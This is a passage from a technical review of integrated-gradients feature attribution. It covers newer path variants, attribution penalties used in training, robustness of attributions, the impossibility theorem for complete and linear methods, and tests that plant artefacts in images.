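wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

These weights are as even as possible while still giving a required amount of emphasis to features with large squared gradients. The temperature τ controls that emphasis, and a value of 3 worked well on several networks. Myana and colleagues prove a bound, proportional to 1/τ, on the instability that changing weights add to the attribution. The proof assumes a smooth gradient, which ReLU networks lack.

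The table compares the three rules on F = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. The third feature has no effect on F.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised, τ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Every row adds up to 1, but neither reweighting rule can give a negative attribution when the output rises steadily. Both rules violate linearity. IDGI can also credit a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. The entropy-regularised rule violates the dummy axiom, since even a gradient of zero gets a positive weight. It is also sensitive to the scale of the output, so doubling F raises the share of x₁ from 61% to 98% unless the user also quadruples τ.

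As τ grows, the weights approach the equal split, which is perfectly smooth but contains no information about the features. This affects how to interpret the method's most impressive results. Myana and colleagues report that the method improved stability about 55-fold over the next-best method on ImageNet, and they introduce two noise scores on which it also leads by a wide margin. In their tests, the noise score keeps improving as τ rises, even after the explanations become less informative. Two of the three stability scores measure changes in absolute units, which favours small, evenly spread attributions. For one Transformer, ViT-Base, the lead was about 31-fold on such a score, but only 1.4-fold on the score that divides by the size of the attributions. On insertion, deletion and a related test, the average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44%.

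### Paths through distributions

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs. Its method, Reveal-IG, explains the model's average output over this distribution as it narrows around the input. For images, each pixel has a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The path starts at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 in normalised units, and ends at μᵢ = xᵢ and σᵢ = 0.25. A pixel's attribution is the sum of the effects of moving its mean and reducing its standard deviation.

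For F = x², the average output over inputs with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ² + σ². Moving the mean from 0 to 2 contributes 4, and narrowing σ from 1 to 0.25 contributes −0.9375. The total, 3.0625, equals the change in the average output, from 1 to 4.0625, but F itself changes by 4 between 0 and 2. Completeness therefore holds only for the averaged model. The dummy and linearity axioms hold if the final spread is fixed in advance. A variant that adjusts the spread to the model's sensitivity does not satisfy linearity.

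At least for images, Reveal-IG resembles earlier methods. One can draw a random image ε once and write every sample as μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ. Each ε then gives an ordinary path through pixel space from ε to x + 0.25ε. By the chain rule, Reveal-IG averages the attributions over all these paths, much like IG with random-noise baselines and some noise left on the input.

The tabular version, which is more novel, draws each feature's values from the training data and gradually favours those near the value being explained. It therefore doesn't need the model's gradient with respect to its inputs, and works on decision trees. However, it treats the features as independent, so it may combine values that never occur together.

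To show the effect of averaging, Murphy and Shrestha place a bump in an otherwise flat function of two features and move it around a circle, always far from the explained input. IG's attributions change sharply when the bump crosses the line from the baseline to the input, while Reveal-IG's change less. The extra sampling raised the time per image from 0.165 to 1.1 seconds. On a table of bicycle rentals, Reveal-IG took about 1.5 seconds per prediction, roughly a thousand times as long as IG.

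### Comparing the gains

The published improvements are hard to combine because the papers use different networks, images and fill-in values. But three papers from 2026 include IG, Blur IG and Guided IG in the same tables. Higher scores are better in every row except deletion.

| Paper and test on ImageNet | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectral Integrated Gradients*: insertion minus deletion, ResNet-18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
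| Murphy and Shrestha: insertion minus deletion, ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.133 | 0.196 |
| Murphy and Shrestha: same, positive attributions only | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.234 |
| Myana and colleagues: insertion, ResNet-101 | 0.395 | 0.310 | 0.381 | 0.489 |
| Myana and colleagues: deletion, ResNet-101 | 0.388 | 0.430 | 0.577 | 0.327 |

Blur IG and Guided IG improve on IG in the first two papers, but both do worse than IG on this network in the third. Guided IG had a worse deletion score than IG on all six networks that Myana and colleagues report for ImageNet, but a better score on all three networks in the spectral paper. The networks and test settings differ, so both results may be correct, but anyone claiming that Guided IG finds the important pixels better than IG should name the test.

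The baseline also confounds the comparison. In the spectral paper's table, Blur IG starts from a blurred image, while IG and Guided IG start from black. Part of Blur IG's advantage may therefore come from its starting point rather than its route. A fair test of a new path should give every method the same endpoints.

Each new method also tends to do best on the scores its authors emphasise. Reveal-IG has a large lead on tests that use the sign of the attributions, which Murphy and Shrestha present as its main strength, but it falls slightly behind Blur IG on ResNet-50 when the ranking ignores signs. IG2 had the best scores on ImageNet in its own paper, including an AUC of 0.805 against 0.536 for IG. In the spectral paper, it scored only modestly above IG on ImageNet with ResNet-18 (0.182 against 0.159) and well below IG on photographs of flowers (0.019 against 0.177). The spectral method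 scored highest on all three ImageNet networks, but on the flowers with ResNet-18 it came third, behind Blur IG and a method that searches for paths at random.

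## Training models to have chosen attributions

When attributions show that a model relies on the wrong features, further training on similar data may not correct it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an image model used on chest X-rays. One component of the model reads the text annotations in the corners of the images. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on X-rays, the component still read the annotations in 121 of the 123 images where it had before. The annotations correlate with disease in the training data, so the ordinary training loss does not penalize the model for using them.

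An attribution prior supplies a reason. It is a penalty, added to the training loss, that is small when the model's attributions have a chosen property. Training then minimises

L(θ) + λ × Ω(attributions),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the usual prediction loss, Ω is the penalty and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must predict a number that equals both x₁ and x₂ in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero sets each to 1/2. If x₁ is a known artefact, adding the penalty (w₁x₁)², the square of x₁'s attribution with a zero baseline, to the loss moves the solution to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The model still fits perfectly and no longer fails when x₁ changes. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) points out that IG satisfies its axioms on a penalised model as on any other, because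 the penalty changes only the model.

The extra computation comes from differentiating twice. The attributions contain ∂F/∂xᵢ, so adjusting a weight θⱼ requires the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ. With m-step IG, the program must compute and differentiate m gradients for every example at every training step. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small text classifier in 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with ten-step IG and 30 minutes with fifty steps.

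### Penalties on the gradient

The first penalties of this kind used the plain gradient, which is much cheaper. In 1992 Drucker and LeCun had shown that shrinking all of a network's input gradients can improve its accuracy on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, shrank only the gradients of features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their penalty is

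Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)²,

where pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. They did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because these can properly be small when the model is confident.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square added in a random corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. With a penalty on the squares, its test accuracy was about 96%, the same as when the network was trained on the original digits. In a second experiment, they added four informative but irrelevant flower measurements to a table of tumour data. Removing these from the test set lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly affected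 the penalised network.

Choosing λ is hard because validation data usually contain the same artefact and so favour a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal in size. With much larger values, the network predicted at random.

Saturation limits the gradient penalty just as it limits the gradient as an explanation. If an artefact takes only the values 0 and 1, and the output jumps between them but is flat near each, the gradient with respect to the artefact is zero at every training example, so the penalty is zero even though the artefact determines the prediction. IG with a baseline of 0 would attribute the whole jump to the artefact.

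### Smoothness, gene networks and sparsity

Erion and colleagues made it practical to penalise path attributions during training by using expected gradients, which needs as little as one extra gradient per example at each step. Other examples in the same batch serve as baselines. They also penalised relations between features' attributions instead of setting a target for each feature. Below, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i for one example, and φ̄ᵢ is its average size over the data.

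| Desired property | Penalty | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixels have similar attributions | Sum of \|φᵢ − φⱼ\| over neighbouring pixels | Classifying images |
| Related genes have similar importance | Sum of Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j | Predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs |
| A few features carry most of the importance | −2 times the Gini coefficient of the φ̄ᵢ | Predicting survival from 100 patients |

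The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, is 0 when all features have equal importance and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all the importance.

The image prior had the least convincing results. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one under heavy random noise, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues allowed a loss of only one percentage point, the gain under noise was modest, and penalising plain gradients gave a similar one. The gradient penalty also did about as well on handwritten digits.

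The experiment with the gene prior has better controls. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. Over ten training runs, the prior significantly improved predictions (p = 0.002). Neither a randomly rewired gene network nor the same number of extra training rounds without the penalty significantly improved on an unpenalised model, so the gain seems to come from the biological information. Applying the same penalty to gradients did not help significantly. Erion and colleagues also report that, with the prior, the model's most important genes belonged to many more known biological pathways, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty is designed to spread importance among linked genes.

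The sparsity prior was tested on 200 small training sets drawn from a health survey of 13,000 people. Models trained with it were, on average, sparser and more accurate than models trained with standard weight penalties or with the Gini penalty on gradients. Penalising the total size of the expected gradients worked less well than applying the Gini penalty to them, so the form of the penalty mattered as well as the attribution method.

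One random sample per example gives a noisy estimate of the attributions. Erion and colleagues argue that the errors average out over many training steps. This is true for the attributions themselves but not for a penalty that squares them, because the average square of a noisy estimate is the square of its mean plus its variance. In the earlier example of x² with two baselines, the exact attribution was 3.5, whose square is 12.25, but the square of a one-sample estimate averages 15.33. Because of this added variance, the penalty also acts on differences between baselines and between points on the line.

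This may partly explain what Hesse and colleagues found when they repeated the sparsity experiment. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match a network without biases, for which a single gradient gives exact IG. With more samples, it did slightly better than the bias-free network. They also found that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was about 130 times slower with 32 samples than with the bias-free shortcut.

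### Identity terms in toxic-comment classifiers

Liu and Avci used IG to correct a classifier of Wikipedia comments that had learned to treat words for social groups as signs of abuse. The classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, and IG attributed most of the first score to "gay". Liu and Avci added the penalty Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is a word's attribution and tᵢ its target, and set the target to zero for a list of identity terms. After training, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

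They compared this with two simpler remedies on the original comments and on sentences built from templates, such as "Being ___ is wonderful", with different identity terms in the blank. Each error gap in the table is the sum, over all identity terms, of the difference between the error rate for that term and the overall rate.

| Training | F1 score, original comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
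|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing the terms makes the classifier treat all groups identically but greatly reduces its accuracy. The penalty achieved nearly equal treatment without that loss of accuracy. Its main drawback, as Liu and Avci acknowledge, is that the classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. Someone must also write the list of terms.

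They also tried the opposite intervention, setting a target attribution of 1 for known swear words to help a classifier learn from little data. This helped considerably when they used 1% or 5% of the training comments, and less as the data grew. The target conflicts with completeness because the output is a probability, so a comment's attributions can add up to at most 1. Two listed words in the same comment can both have attributions of 1 only if the other words' attributions total −1 or less. The penalty can therefore push attributions towards their targets but can't always make them get there.

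### Stable attributions and adversarial training

A different kind of penalty asks for attributions that barely change when the input barely changes. Attackers can alter an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the attribution map moves elsewhere, and Lundstrom and colleagues' example of |x₁ − x₂| shows that IG can jump even without an attacker. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train against this by applying IG to the loss itself. The training example x serves as the baseline, and the explained input is a slightly altered copy x̃. Their objective for each example is

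ℓ(x) + λ × max s(IG of ℓ from x to x̃),

where ℓ is the loss with the correct label held fixed, s measures the size of the attributions, and the maximum covers all permitted alterations x̃.

If s simply adds up the attributions and λ = 1, completeness turns this into a familiar formula. The attributions sum to ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x), so the objective is

ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x̃).

Standard adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss to make predictions robust. It therefore already penalises attributions, but only weakly. If an alteration adds 5 to the loss through one pixel and removes 5 through another, the attributions sum to zero and neither is penalised.

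Summing absolute values instead gives 10 and closes this gap. It also recovers the older penalty on the input gradient of the loss as a special case. If IG is estimated with a single step at x and each pixel can move by at most ε, the largest possible sum of absolute attributions is ε × Σᵢ |∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|. For a linear classifier with a standard convex loss, the plain sum and the absolute sum lead to the same training objective, because the worst alteration moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, leaving no negative attributions to cancel positive ones.

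Chen and colleagues tested two versions on four image collections, adding the absolute sum to the ordinary loss in one and to the worst-case loss in the other. They attacked the attributions while keeping the predictions unchanged, and measured how many pixels remained among the most important.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Important pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
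| Clothing | Ordinary | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% |
| Clothing | Ordinary loss + penalty | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% |
| Clothing | Worst-case loss + penalty | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% |
| Flowers | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% |
| Flowers | Ordinary loss + penalty | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% |
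| Flowers | Worst-case loss + penalty | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% |

On the flower dataset, adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement, as the derivation suggests it might. Adding the explicit penalty made attributions more stable still on all four datasets, but on three of them it made predictions somewhat less robust than adversarial training alone did.

The optimisation was also far from complete. When training on handwritten digits stopped, the prediction loss was about 1 and the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was the second derivatives, which made training unstable in deeper networks. A stronger penalty in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* raised the share of unchanged pixels on the clothing images from 72.08% to 81.50%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*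 (2026) compared several training strategies and found adversarial training particularly effective on CIFAR-10, but warns that stability scores alone do not show the trade-offs with accuracy and training time.

Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that stable attributions might also help remove spurious correlations. There is reason to doubt this, because a label that a hospital prints on every scan survives small changes to the image. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on the label and still have stable attributions.

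### Whether penalised models change their reasons

A low penalty after training shows only that the optimisation succeeded. A high localisation score has the same limitation when the model was trained to keep its attributions inside the object, because the score measures whether they fall there.

A model can satisfy a penalty on its attributions without changing its predictions. Erion and colleagues noticed that a model could make its attributions as smooth as required by shrinking them all towards zero, so they rescaled each attribution map before measuring its smoothness.

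Another loophole is specific to IG. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂(3x₂ − 2),

where both features are always 0 or 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the model depends on x₁ as much as on x₂. But on the line to (1, 1), the slope for x₁ is 3α² − 2α, which averages zero. IG therefore gives x₁ an attribution of zero on every possible example, and a penalty on that attribution has no effect. A squared penalty on a single random sample would detect the dependence, because the squared slope averages 0.13. The sampling noise in expected gradients is thus useful when the aim is to make a model ignore a feature.

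Nothing suggests that ordinary training often finds such functions, but because they are possible, evidence that a model has stopped using a feature has to come from its behaviour. The most direct test is to change the suspect feature and check whether the predictions change too. The experiments with random grey squares, missing flower measurements and template sentences all did this, and in all three the penalised models had largely stopped using the feature. But the researchers knew exactly which features to penalise. Knowing this is harder when a shortcut overlaps with real evidence, as the colour of an object might.

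*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) is less favourable to penalties on explanations. It reports that earlier methods needed strong smoothing of the model's parameters to work. This is plausible for gradient penalties, because they constrain the model only close to the training examples. The paper instead proposes altering the irrelevant region during training and requiring the prediction to stay correct. In a comparison of seven methods on four data sets, two versions of this approach beat all the earlier ones, and combining them with a light gradient penalty worked best. The perturbations can require a lot of computation, and people still have to mark the irrelevant regions.

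Comparisons between penalties don't show a consistent winner either. In results that Erion and colleagues cite, a method that penalises the contribution of whole groups of features did better than both gradients and expected gradients on coloured digits, but worse than both on digits with grey decoys.

Even a successful penalty only stops the model from using particular features. Penalties also rely on known "wrong reasons", which *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes as a basic difference from its own approach. Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks, penalising each for using the features its predecessors had relied on. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, but later networks sometimes went back to them. When several sets of features predict the label, blocking one may lead the model to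 a good reason or to another shortcut.

Some recent work also automates the choice of what to suppress. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) flags a feature if its attribution is large, its gradient is steep or its attribution is unstable. For the first two criteria, it also checks the feature against a reference model. This saves annotation work, but an error in the attributions or the reference model can remove a useful feature from the classifier.

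For language models, much of the research trains attention weights to match words that people have highlighted as reasons for a label. This is a looser constraint than a penalty on IG, because attention weights show how much the network draws on each position, not how much each word contributed to the output. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this training on six data sets with four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. It helped BERT recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks and models. Highlighted words that were enough on their own to predict the label were no more likely to improve the classifier than less informative ones. The earlier studies they review also report mixed results.

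## What a complete and linear attribution reveals about a model

The one-feature models F = x and G = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness therefore gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But F rises with x everywhere, while G peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls, so raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases F to 1.1 and reduces G to 0.88. If the output were a credit score, an applicant scored by F should raise x and one scored by G should lower it, but both would get the same explanation.

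Another complete method would not help, because when a model has only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole change in output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves the same for models that have many features but use only one. The dummy axiom requires the unused features to receive zero attribution, so by completeness the remaining feature must receive the entire change.

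IG's attribution per unit of movement is an average slope, which is 1 for both F and G. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes explanations as statistics of functions, and this average slope is one such statistic. Many functions can have the same average slope but different slopes at the input.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general result. They consider a user who sees the attributions at x but not the model and must choose between two claims about the model's behaviour near x, such as that a small increase in feature i raises the output or that it lowers the output.

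The theorem covers complete and linear methods, but it requires only a weak form of linearity. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature's attribution must depend only on its own term. Completeness then fixes the attribution at fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ). IG, expected gradients and baseline Shapley all meet these conditions, with this difference averaged over baselines if the method uses several. Guided IG also meets them, although it violates full linearity, because each term of an additive model contributes the same amount along every path.

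Two assumptions matter. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the claims describe, or, for a distribution of baselines, enough of them must. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, which is normally far from the input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with freely chosen values elsewhere. One ReLU per feature can be enough. For example, the network

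(11/9)x − (20/9)ReLU(x − 0.9)

rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. It has the same attribution as F = x but the opposite behaviour near the input.

The proof works the same way with many features:

1. Choose any list of attributions (a₁, …, aₙ). Take one model whose output rises with feature i near x, and another whose output falls.
2. Outside the neighbourhood, bend each one-feature term so that it changes by exactly aⱼ between the baseline and the input, for every feature j.
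3. Both models now have the same attributions. Any rule for reading attributions must therefore answer "rises" with the same probability, p, for both.
4. The rule is right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second.

The rule's lowest success rate when one claim is true and its lowest success rate when the other is true cannot add up to more than 1. A biased coin that ignores the attributions does equally well, so in this sense the method is no better than random guessing. Knowing the prediction F(x) does not help, since both models can share it.

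Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, where the user must choose which way to change a feature, as when advising a rejected applicant. They also apply it to spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all. For example, with the function 4x(1 − x) and a baseline of 0, x has an attribution of 0 at x = 1, although the slope there is −4.

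The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG's do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

### Worst cases and typical models

The theorem sets a severe standard because it considers only the worst model in a rich class. Suppose a rule reports that a model uses a feature whenever the feature's exact IG attribution is not zero. By the dummy axiom, such a report is never wrong. But the rule fails to report that 4x(1 − x) uses x, so its lowest success rates are 1 for unused features and 0 for used ones. These rates add up to 1, the same as for a coin flip, even though a non-zero attribution proves that the model uses the feature.

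Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a less pessimistic average-case result, in which the attribution still has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The error rate can depend on the number of bends. In a simple example, the line from baseline to input is divided into equal pieces, and the slope on each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The attribution then has the same sign as the slope at the input in 75% of cases with three pieces, 64% with nine and 54% with 101.

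In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. If the decision is whether to raise or lower x, the attribution improves accuracy over guessing by 25 percentage points when the function has three linear pieces, but by only 4 when it has 101. Sotoudeh and Thakur found thousands of pieces on a typical line in their image classifiers. These percentages do not carry over directly to a trained network, however, because they assume that the slopes of the pieces are independent, and in a trained network they are not.

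A limit on curvature gives the user a firmer guarantee. If the slope for feature i changes by at most M per unit of distance, the average slope along a line of length D differs from the slope at the input by at most MD/2. For G, M is 4 and D is 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the gap between the average slope of 1 and the slope of −1 at the input. If the user knew that M was below 2, an attribution of 1 would prove that the output was rising at the input.

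Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related theorem for any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity. If the model's curvature is small, the attributions are close to the gradient multiplied by x − x'. But they also assume that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal attributions, which is not true of IG. With a baseline of (0, 0), adding sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/√k to a model changes its output by at most 1/√k but changes the IG attribution of x₁ at (1, 1) by √k. The bound MD/2 does not need this assumption. However, it does not apply to ReLU networks, whose slopes jump, and few users know M for a smooth network.

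Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalise the role of prior knowledge. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. Over all differentiable functions, the gradient at a point is not informative, because a function can have any gradient there and do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if the gradients are known to be bounded and to change slowly. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow trees.

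With one fixed baseline, IG behaves like the methods that Günther and colleagues analysed. They did not analyse IG, and suggest that it might behave differently because its path covers a larger region. But if a model has at least two features, the line from the baseline to the input has zero volume. One can therefore change a function inside a thin tube around the line until its IG attributions match those of any other function, while keeping its values the same almost everywhere else. This argument does not cover expected gradients, which uses lines that can fill much of the input space.

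They suggest that developers disclose limits on a model's complexity, or certify that its explanations change slowly around the input. Without such information, they find it hard to imagine that these explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Their theorems support the demand for more information, but training does not produce arbitrary functions, so how informative an attribution is for trained networks remains an empirical question.

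### A baseline close to the input

Moving the baseline close to the input breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. With a baseline of 0.9, F gets an attribution of 0.1 and G gets −0.08, so the signs now show whether each output is rising or falling near the input. But these attributions account only for the change in output between x = 0.9 and x = 1, not for why the output is 1 instead of 0.

It is also hard to know how close the baseline must be to the input. For G at x = 1, the attribution has the correct sign for every baseline between 0.5 and 1, and the wrong sign for every baseline from 0 up to 0.5. A user who doesn't know G can't find this threshold from a single attribution. As the baseline approaches the input, the attribution per unit of input change approaches the gradient, which takes less computation to calculate directly.

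*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example of the opposite problem, where the attribution changes while the model's behaviour stays the same. The model is x₁ − x₂², evaluated at (16, 4), where the slope for x₂ is −8. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if its reference values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and 12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. Expected gradients gives the same two numbers because the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Both attributions are correct comparisons with their reference groups, but the applicant can't work out what to do from either one.

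A baseline can also be a specific alternative that matters to the user. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) breaks down the difference in output between an input and its counterfactual, an altered input that receives a different decision. This helps a user see which parts of a proposed change contributed most to that difference. It does not show whether a smaller change, or one in another direction, would also have changed the decision.

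### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model does not need to infer its behaviour from attributions. For recourse, the user can change the feature and look at the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluations of the model can answer a precisely defined question, and estimate that one example requires about 20,000 of them.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows why the number is this size. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and the user wants its average over random changes near x. With 95% confidence, estimating this average to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 evaluations, and to within 0.05 about 740. These counts do not depend on the number of features, but a question about a different feature or range of changes usually needs new evaluations.

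This reply is the strongest for developers and auditors. It is less useful to a rejected applicant who receives only an explanation and can't query the model. It also requires someone to state the question exactly, including how far the feature moves and whether other features move with it. An attribution can still help choose which of 150,000 pixels to test, as long as the conclusion is based on the test rather than the attribution.

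The plain gradient directly measures the effect of very small changes and takes little compute. It is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it correctly returns 1 for F and −1 for G.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle inside language models. Their method learns a ranking of a model's components by repeatedly keeping the top-ranked ones, replacing the rest with their values on a contrasting input, and adjusting the ranking to preserve the original output. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply because only the order of the scores matters, so the method does not have to satisfy completeness or linearity. More importantly, they argue, it optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

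Falling outside the theorem's scope does not in itself make a method better, since a list of random numbers also falls outside it. The second reason is more convincing, but only for the task used in training. A ranking that preserves a model's answer when other components are replaced does not show how the answer responds to a small change in one component.

### Dividing, changing and removing

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number to answer three questions: how to divide F(x) − F(x') among the features, what happens if a feature changes a little, and what happens if it is removed. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) separates removal from small changes, under the names ablation and sensitivity analysis. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) distinguishes local sensitivity from the accumulated sensitivity that path methods measure. The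 answers can all differ, as these examples with a baseline of zero show:

| Model | Input | IG attribution of x₁ | Slope for x₁ | Fall in output when x₁ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₁² | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

IG divides the change in a model's prediction among its features. When features interact, the division depends on a rule for sharing their joint effect, and no experiment on the model can show that the rule is right. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) gives an example in which the average effects of two features add up to 9%, but together they raise one person's prediction by 11%. An attribution might assign 6.5% to one and 4.5% to the other, which accounts for the whole 11%, but we can't use these shares to predict what would happen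 if only one feature changed.

The gradient at the input measures the effect of a small change. Sarpong and Commey list "increasing feature i by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution" among the readings that attributions do not support. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), however, states that IG can describe the effect of infinitesimal changes as well as a feature's influence relative to a baseline. The claim about infinitesimal changes is true if the slope is constant along the line, but not for G.

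If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's IG attribution equals the change in output from resetting that feature to its baseline value. If features interact, the attribution can be smaller than this change, as for x₁x₂, or larger, as for min(1, x₁ + x₂). Completeness guarantees only that the attributions sum to the change from resetting all the features at once.

Agreement between attribution methods does not show that they correctly predict the effect of removing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared rankings of features inside a language model with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one part of the experiment, the rankings from IG, SHAP and a third method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but matched the measured effects poorly.

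The same paper suggests that deleting something can spread its effect over many internal features, each of which changes too little to detect, so a null result in a removal experiment does not prove that no feature carries the effect. Redundancy can also hide a feature's role, as in the last row of the table.

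## Tests with planted evidence and with human readers

If a classifier can succeed only by using a watermark planted in its images, its attribution maps should highlight the watermark. Researchers can use this to test attribution methods on trained networks, where the true reasons for a prediction are normally unknown. The difficulty is ensuring that the classifier depends on the watermark rather than the rest of the picture.

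### Making the artefact the only clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the original content useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label at random.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every photograph with the positive label.
3. Train a classifier on the altered photographs.
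4. Add up the absolute attributions in the region where the artefact can appear, and divide by the total for the whole image.

A classifier that ignores the artefact is right half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images by luck is below one in 10⁴³, so any classifier that accurate must be using the artefact. The region in step 4 must cover everywhere the artefact could appear, because a missing watermark is also evidence.

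Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, 70 of which passed 95% accuracy, and tested five attribution methods on them. None consistently put nearly all of the attribution on the artefact. They did not test plain IG, but GradientSHAP, an implementation of expected gradients, gave the best results, with the whole test set as baselines. On average it put 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. It did best on watermarks, and better on large ones than on small ones, which is a drawback because people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

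A share near 100% is a somewhat strict standard, however, because taking absolute values adds up noise that would otherwise cancel. Suppose that 1,000 watermark pixels each have an attribution of 0.001, and 49,000 other pixels have attributions of magnitude 0.0001, half positive and half negative. The watermark accounts for the whole change in output, but its share of the absolute total is only 1/(1 + 4.9), or 17%.

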